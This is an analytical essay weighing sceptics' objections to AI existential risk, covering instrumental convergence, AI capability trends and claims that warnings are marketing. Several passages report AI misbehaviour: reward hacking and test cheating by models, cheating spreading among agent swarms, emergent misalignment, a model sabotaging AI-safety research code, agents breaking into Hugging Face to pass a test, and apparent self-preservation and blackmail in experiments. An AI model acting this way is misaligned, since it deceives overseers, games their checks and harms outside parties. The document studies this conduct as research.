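Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that becoming a billionaire would help with many plans, but Gallow doesn't try because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He could use the money, but he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may refuse a means that serves one of them at the expense of the others. The argument for existential risk also requires more than a desire for some power,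 since an agent can want to be paid every month, as Thorstad does, without wanting permanent control over humanity.

Gallow calculated what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. In one example, the agent sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes, the agent should take the first only if it prefers that prize to the other four. The chance of this is one in five, so it will wait on the first day 80% of the time. Random desires therefore favour keeping options open.

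They also favour keeping the same desires. Suppose the agent will later choose between A and B, but could first let someone change its desires so that it is certain to choose A. It should agree only if it prefers getting A with changed desires to both of the outcomes it could reach with its desires unchanged. If the values it assigns to these three outcomes are independent random draws, the chance that it should agree is one in three. Gallow found a third bias, towards choices that leave less to luck.

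But Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. The choice that keeps more options open can even be the more dangerous one. For example, an agent might have to choose between playing safe, which ends the game, and playing Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if it survives. Roulette has more possible choices after it, so an agent with random desires will tend to play. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false, and that keeping the same desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even that item in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

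Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* objects to the word "help", because an action helps with a goal only in comparison with some other action. Almost any agent would do better with enormous resources than with none, but this is no threat as long as the agent can easily get a moderate amount. The threat depends on the claim that almost any agent would do better with enormous resources than with moderate ones, which Sharadin thinks is false. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

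One could reply, drawing on Bostrom's machine that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, that a second dollar might make the gum very slightly more certain, in case the first one blows away. But an agent that wanted its gum now would not accept even a short delay for so small a benefit. The benefit would matter only to an agent with nothing to lose by taking more.

These papers seriously weaken the idea that almost any goal makes a machine dangerous. They are a weaker objection to the worry about the machines companies are building, because nobody picks an AI's goals at random. Training should bring an AI's goals much closer to what people want than a random draw would. But customers pay for agents that finish long, difficult tasks, where money, computing power and access to other systems often help. Gallow ends by calling for more careful empirical work on the desires AI systems are likely to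 have, if they have any.

### Cheating on tasks

The best-documented behaviour of this kind is reward hacking. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

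Pinker's premise was true of this program, which had no ambition. Its only goal was the score its designers had given it, yet it still did something they had not intended. It did nothing outside the game, however, and Thorstad notes that many of the standard examples involve very simple systems like this one. In another example, an agent learned to put a bucket over its head because it was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes.

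Language models might do better, since they understand what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as evidence that such a model would not pursue a badly worded goal without regard for the harm it caused.

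A model's statements about a request don't always predict what it will do. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research engineering tasks, but in below 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the difference was partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. The researchers then asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this kind of cheating, and it said no every time. Understanding the user's wishes had not been enough to prevent the cheating, as Russell had told Brooks to expect from a machine with the wrong objective.

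By late 2026 the rates vary enormously. Gray Swan, a security start-up, tested agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The worst model in the table cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, and one Google model cheated nearly eight times as often as another. This supports LeCun, because it suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model and is not simply a result of greater ability. The strongest models in the table also cheat least. But ten years after the boat race, some models were still cheating in more than half of their runs. If ordinary work resembled the tests, even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases in a million runs.

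Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

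This is hard to reconcile with the view that each agent has a fixed goal. An agent that simply wanted the highest score should have cheated even when it was alone. The agents also hadn't just learned what they could get away with, because having a cheat rejected did little to prevent further cheating. Their behaviour looks more like imitation, which is harder to call a desire but doesn't make a large group of agents any safer.

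### Traits that nobody asked for

Russell quotes LeCun as saying that machines would not have destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them". But developers reward behaviour rather than building in a network's tendencies by hand, and they find out afterwards what the network has learned. Thorstad describes a small agent that learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarcer than chests. In a new setting with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and neglected the chests. Nobody had told it to value keys, but collecting them had always gone along with reward.

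In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to programming. In about 20% of its answers, it gave malicious advice or made claims such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class.

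The second result is more informative. The code was the same, so the model must have picked up something from the apparent intention behind it, perhaps a general pattern of acting like someone who would harm a user. Nobody had trained it to talk about enslaving people, but the researchers had deliberately trained it on thousands of examples of sabotage, and they mostly measured what it said rather than what it did. OpenAI later found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely undo the change, which supports LeCun's belief that people can correct a machine's objectives.

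Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested a more natural route the same year. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, and in 12% of runs it tried to sabotage code for research on AI safety. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the other misbehaviour, although the model went on cheating. As in Betley's control, the wider misbehaviour depended more on how the act was presented than on the act itself.

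Models' choices between outcomes provide a different kind of evidence. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes and asked which they preferred. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would produce circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. These cycles became rare in the largest models, and a single scale of values could predict most of their choices. Some of those values were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's ranking of lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. GPT-4o might deny this ranking if asked directly.

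These preferences are much broader than a chess program's, and nobody had set them as a training target. But they are choices about imaginary events, and answering a questionnaire consistently is different from pursuing a goal. The format can also exaggerate a weak preference, because the model has to pick a side. When Ariba Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to a similar comparison, GPT-4o usually took it. The original study also found that more capable models tended to be more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

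Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran the most direct test of instrumental convergence in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. If pursuing goals teaches a model to value survival and resources, reinforcement learning should make it reason that way more often. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers had released versions saved at many points during training. Sixteen of these versions answered the same 76 prompts on subjects such as avoiding shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and self-copying. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

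| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning to imitate example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46.1% |
| At the end of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The final fall counts against the simple prediction, and a larger version of the model also ended lower than it began. The early peak is much less certain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at that point, compared with 88% at the end. The fall also looks smaller on the judge's original scale from 0 to 1, where the average score dropped by about a quarter. Alparslan and colleagues tested a small model's written answers, not its actions. Its training rewarded correct answers to self-contained problems, where power and resources would have been little use. This is good evidence that reinforcement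 learning does not automatically teach a model to seek power, but weak evidence about agents trained to run a business or manage a computer network.

*Institutional AI* (2026) cites a review that found strong evidence of AI systems exploiting badly specified goals but no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking. It says current systems are probably not sophisticated enough for such power-seeking. That may be right, but a sceptic can fairly reply that Pinker also predicted its absence.

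### Reading motives into machines

Some researchers think the field has been too quick to attribute motives to AI systems. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could make sentences, but when he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts and often copying their signs.

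Summerfield and colleagues saw the same habits in the newer research: too much trust in striking anecdotes, too few proper comparisons, vague theories, and words such as "scheming" that assume the motive the experiment is supposed to establish. They wanted researchers to define what they were looking for and to test more ordinary explanations first. They did not say that the risk was imaginary or that the research should stop.

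The criticism is fair to some of the best-known stories, such as the usual retelling of GPT-4's excuse to the TaskRabbit worker. Google DeepMind's work on shutdown traced most of the apparent self-preservation to a duller cause, unclear instructions. The criticism is less fair to the experiments by Betley and Vaid, because Betley tested an obvious alternative explanation with the security class comparison, and Vaid fixed the plans before seeing the results.

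Researchers disagreed about whether apes had language, so little was left of the claim that they did once Nim's signs turned out to be mostly copied. The AI debate is different because safety depends first on what a system does. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, the company has the same problem whether the agent was scheming, imitating another agent or continuing a familiar kind of story.

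A model's motive still matters for predicting what it will do. A model that blackmails a fictional executive because the scene resembles a thriller may never do so in a real office, but one that does it to reach a goal could do it wherever blackmail works, and might hide the attempt if it expected to be caught. Until researchers can tell these cases apart more reliably, both sceptics and people worried about AI risk can explain most of the experiments in their own terms.

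### Obeying too narrowly

On one such account, an AI that cheats is being too obedient. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, took this view of the agents that attacked Hugging Face to pass their test. He told Stokel-Walker that the system had not gone rogue, because it had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, agreed that it need not have had malicious goals of its own. But he thought "rogue" was a reasonable word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, since breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

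Woodward's description suits the boat better than it suits the agents. The score was the boat's only instruction, and it followed that instruction perfectly. A language model also receives a request in plain words, and o3 could correctly identify its cheating as something the user had not asked for. A model like that is doing what its training rewarded, and the request is only part of that, so the problem is not that it takes the user too literally.

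This is partly reassuring, because a system whose only goal is to pass a test has no plans for the rest of the world. Its goal may end with the test, just as the robot's reason to stay on ends once the coffee has arrived. Developers can also write better tests and penalize the cheating they find. The large differences between models in Gray Swan's results suggest that these measures help.

But a machine's lack of desires is reassuring only when its task is small. Russell compares a machine with the wrong objective to the genie in the lamp, or to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. No one in these stories has to intend harm, and the damage depends on how much power is used to carry out the request. An agent that cheats on a programming exercise wastes a few hours of someone's time, but one that manages a power grid or trains the next generation of AI could do far more harm in the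 same way, and people would have less chance to correct the objective and try again.

Perfect obedience would bring a different danger. Pinker considered a human villain who built robots to commit mass murder, and thought the plan unlikely to work, partly because the villain would have to recruit and manage a team of loyal, competent and secretive accomplices. Recruiting them would be hard because most people have desires of their own, including a desire not to take part in mass murder. A machine that wanted nothing and did whatever its owner said would remove that obstacle.

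## "It is exaggerated": claims about what AI can do

People who call warnings about AI hype usually have in mind some version of the argument that a machine that can't do very much is no threat to humanity, whatever its goals and whoever controls it. But the word "hype" covers three separate claims: that AI's abilities are overstated, that its economic effects are overstated, and that any danger is too distant to matter now. Someone can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, a program that proves famous theorems may do nothing for a supermarket's profits.

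Sceptics have made all three claims in public since 2015, and some of them predicted enough for others to check.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company, when he compared the risk of AI turning evil with overpopulation on Mars. The interview appeared in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub reposted on 27 February 2015. Ng said that people might have colonised Mars in a few hundred years and that overpopulation might then be a serious problem, but that working on it now would not be productive. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that he didn't know. He repeated the comparison at a conference a year later. Fortune (2016) quoted him as saying that he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to be on one.

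Ng pointed out that Chinese–English translation programs had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet translated much worse than people did. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He was partly right, since today's language models depend on the transformer, a newer network design. But Google researchers published it in 2017, two years after his remarks rather than hundreds. The models still need vastly more text than a person does, but they now translate well.

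Nobody can strictly refute Ng's forecast of "hundreds or thousands of years, I don't know". His other claim, that there was no productive work to do yet, is easier to check. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published "The Off-Switch Game" the following year, so some theoretical work was clearly possible, although it is hard to say whether it has made any model safer.

In September 2016 a panel of researchers writing for AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, went further than Ng. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell objected that the panel gave no argument that such robots were probably impossible, and asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He wrote that it was as if leading cancer biologists had announced that they had always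 known there would never be a cure.

Russell read the sentence as denying that human-level AI of any kind was possible, which is a broader claim than the panel made. The sentence has held up well so far as a forecast about robots up to 2030. In 2025, robots could load metal parts but struggled to deliver butter. If the panel made a mistake, it was assuming that the danger would come from robots.

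### Parrots and proofs

A few years later, the argument shifted mainly to language models. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described a language model as a system that joins pieces of text according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" means random.) Most of the paper concerns other problems, such as energy use, prejudice in the training text and readers who mistake fluent writing for understanding. It makes few predictions about what later models would be unable to do.

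Bender had made a clearer one in 2020 with the computational linguist Alexander Koller. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts answering in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words to sticks or bears.

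Current language models answer questions like this easily. A defender of the argument could reply that developers now train them with pictures, human ratings and automatic checks as well as text. That is a fair defence of the theory about meaning, but it gives no reason to expect the models people actually build to fail.

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because a model cannot copy a proof that nobody has written. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. That November, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

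Gebru and Bender (2026) warned against AI companies' hype in *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that the mathematical results from that summer were less original than they looked and that the hacking incidents were due to poor security. They were partly right about security, as the leaky sandboxes showed. Their point about originality may be fair for some of the early results, but it is hard to defend for the Riemann hypothesis. The AI results were also not mainly counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by searching through many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

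Bender also objects to the term "artificial intelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she traces it to a 1955 funding proposal and argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since it covers chess programs, protein prediction and chatbots. Her objection is useful when someone cites success at protein folding as evidence about chatbots, but it has little force against a claim about a specific model and a specific task.

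### The wall

In November 2024 the debate turned to whether progress was ending. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. He expected researchers to find something else to scale. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, made the broader claim that language models had reached diminishing returns. After GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better than this. If the critics were right, he wrote, the next few years would bring steady but gradual advances.

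OpenAI has since published data that bear on Sutskever's narrower claim. In November 2026 it released the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each next piece of text, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. On these lines, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a typical model gave to the correct next piece rose by about 2% a year at first and then about 17%.

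Pretraining was improving slowly in 2024, but on this measure it had been slow since 2022, and it then sped up when standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. The newer trend line covers less than a year, and code from one company may not be typical of other text. The loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. While the loss was falling by only 0.022 a year, models went from writing short pieces of code to finishing tasks that take a programmer hours, partly because developers had found a use for reinforcement learning. Sutskever's narrow claim was reasonable when he made it, but it was wrong to conclude from it that AI would stop getting much better.

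### How long a task can AI finish?

People usually cite METR's chart of task lengths as evidence that AI has kept improving. METR introduced the measure, which it calls the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople have repeatedly reposted the chart, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

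METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and software checks the results. Finally, METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of about 1.2 hours and a 30% chance at one of 48 hours. An agent with a 12-hour time horizon can therefore still fail often at much shorter tasks.

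| Model | When METR published or updated the figure | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About one working week |

The last row comes from a new set of tasks that METR described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figure and a doubling time of 3.6 months. People who study AI for a living had not expected the horizon to rise so fast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she thought these software forecasts were much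 too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

People often misread the chart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the task, and an employee who knew the project would often be faster. The horizon also doesn't divide tasks neatly into possible and impossible. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

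The exact figures are uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a post about the sources of this uncertainty, METR (2026) showed that leaving out tasks whose solutions are public cut the model's horizon from about 12 hours to 7. The researcher also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved on its real results, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because removing occasional failures at very easy tasks made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

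Most of METR's reasonable alternatives gave shorter horizons, but ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is to be expected if the errors affect all models similarly, because halving every horizon doesn't change the doubling time.

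However, a doubling may not always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises smoothly with the time a human needs. Tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early doublings thus took relatively little progress, but the recent ones can't be discounted for the same reason, because they came in the range where difficulty does rise steadily with length.

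### Work that nobody can mark automatically

It is harder for software to check whether a research question is worth asking than whether a program runs. METR's November update included some tasks that software can't easily score. METR asked models to design tests for its own research, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" for models a year earlier. But there are only a few such tasks, so it is hard to tell how fast the models are improving.

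AI models appear to find it especially difficult to judge research on AI safety. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which a model reads pairs of safety proposals and picks the better one. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would score 50%, and people would score an estimated 77%. Because the test has so few pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

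Models also often give a wrong answer when they should decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, found in November that GPT-6.2 Astra did this on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. If it answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to about 24 and decline to answer about 16. Such confident errors are a serious problem for anyone who relies on the answers. But they don't seem to be an unavoidable limit of the technology, because the same firm measured a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

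Inside companies, AI does much worse than a glance at METR's chart would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' use of AI. According to Faisal, models succeeded 80% of the time at real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated estimates were 33 and 41 times as long.

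Part of this gap may come from the 80% threshold. If one request in five fails for reasons unrelated to its length, such as a forgotten attachment or an impossible request, then no task is short enough to reach 80%. Critics have raised the problem of impossible tasks with Naam. His finding about growth is more damaging to the forecasts. A constant gap would only delay when AI reached a given level at real work, but Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

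Hong (2026) reports a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Six models tried real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its own index of AI capabilities. The sceptics are therefore right that test scores overstate how useful AI is at ordinary work, but the scores do measure something, since producing a valid proof takes real ability.

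### Effects on the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, gave the most careful version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They compared AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry. Electric motors made little difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers to benefit from them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread at a similar pace, with companies and regulators slowing it down most where mistakes would be dangerous. They did not argue that AI was useless or would stop improving.

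The economic evidence so far fits this objection well. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and the share was flat. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the related stock market boom. These gains come mostly from building AI, and Furman described the signs that using it makes workers more productive as "debatable and not large".

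Neither figure is conclusive. McKinsey's question has a yes-or-no answer, so the share would stay at 37% even if every company that already benefited doubled its gains. Less than two years have passed since Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, too little time to tell a change that takes decades from one that takes five or ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a prediction that is easier to test. They doubted that AI would meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Since then, Hackenburg and colleagues have found that Claude raised over three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs the donor a little, but few people would call it acting against their own interests in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The result makes their prediction seem less likely to hold, but doesn't refute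 it.

Slow economic effects are weaker evidence about existential risk than they appear. Businesses are slow to adopt AI because they have to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and trust the results. A company that uses AI to develop better AI faces fewer of these obstacles, since its staff already understand the technology and need hardly anyone's permission. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also didn't need any business to adopt them first.

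### How far off is the danger?

METR has provided some of the best support for the view that the danger is not here yet. On 20 October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on aims of their own. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained the models to behave. In June METR (2026) had judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks, although the model did so well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks that the tests could not establish an upper limit on its ability.

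The October review supports sceptics who doubt that today's models are about to end the world. But limited ability only makes models safe temporarily, so developers still need safeguards. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

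How long the models stay limited depends partly on how much they speed up AI research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those who worked with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in the full eight with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial covered only one task, which had an easily measured score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the whole company, and Newsroom America reports that AI may be doubling the pace of progress there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check that claim. Naam called the redactions irresponsible.

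Informed people still disagree about how quickly AI will advance. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

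The two forecasts are for slightly different things, since AI could outdo every expert before every job is automated. The main question between them is how far AI's progress in mathematics can be generalized to other work. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts without asking people to judge them. AI research is partly like this, because developers can measure a program's speed, and partly like the judgement tasks on which METR's staff found that the models did poorly. Patel's dates are plausible if checkable work is enough to drive progress, but Erdil's look better if someone also has to choose the right questions.

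Yet Erdil's forecast gives little support to the view that the danger is too far off to matter. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, just over two years away. In 2019, Russell answered Ng by imagining an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. He wrote that nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say beforehand how long a solution would take. The comparison assumes that the danger is certain, which Ng would not have accepted about AI. But Russell's example allowed fifty years to prepare, whereas Erdil, who argues for the longer wait, puts full automation about fourteen years away.

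## "The warnings are marketing or a distraction"

Some people dismiss warnings about AI because they distrust the people giving them, without disputing any forecast. Some of the most alarming warnings have come from AI companies, which have products to sell and rivals to hold off.

This suspicion spread after 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. The Statement says that preventing human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. So did the heads of three companies building the most advanced systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

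The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the executives were in effect shouting "hold me back!", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. An essay in Undark argued that "doomsaying is great marketing" because a firm that believes AI could end humanity will be afraid of falling behind without it. Gebru made her complaint about investors around the same time, and Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in *Scientific American* of "end-of-humanity hype".

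Ng had once compared the risk to overpopulation on Mars. In October 2023, he said that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download (TechNewsWorld, *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*). Ng had co-founded Google's main AI research team and, according to Business Insider, had taught Altman.

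The best-known recent version comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means bending rules or regulators to an industry's advantage. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he repeated the charge after Amodei published a plan for legislation on 30 November 2026. *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) also raises the possibility that the companies "just want regulation to cement their market position".

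### Three versions of the charge

These critics disagree about what the companies want. Ng and Sacks think companies spread fear to bring in strict rules. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), made nearly the opposite claim, that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". A company could hardly pursue both aims with the same bill, so the two claims need to be tested separately.

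| What the warnings are supposed to achieve | Critics who say so | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and investment | Rushkoff, Bender | Companies warn in general terms but resist rules and delays that cost them money |
| Rules that shut out rivals | Ng, Sacks | Companies push for expensive rules that also bind small firms and downloadable models |
| Less regulation of today's products | *Nature*, Gebru | Companies support rules for future systems and oppose rules for present ones |

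If any of these explained most of the alarm, we would also expect people with nothing to sell to be calmer than the companies, and employees who leave to say the danger was exaggerated.

### What the companies lobbied for

The best test of this objection is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm, but only from models that cost more than $100 million to train. Hardly any start-up could spend that much, so the bill would have done little to burden small rivals. It was a reasonable way to reduce a danger that the developers said they feared.

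OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI bill. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) reported that OpenAI said the bill could "stifle innovation". LAist reported that Google warned California could become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and that more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter saying the bill's vague wording could "kill California tech". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) described how opponents stressed the cost to small businesses, even though the bill was aimed at expensive models. Start-ups had one good reason to worry, because many build on models that larger companies give away, and the bill might have made those companies less willing to release them.

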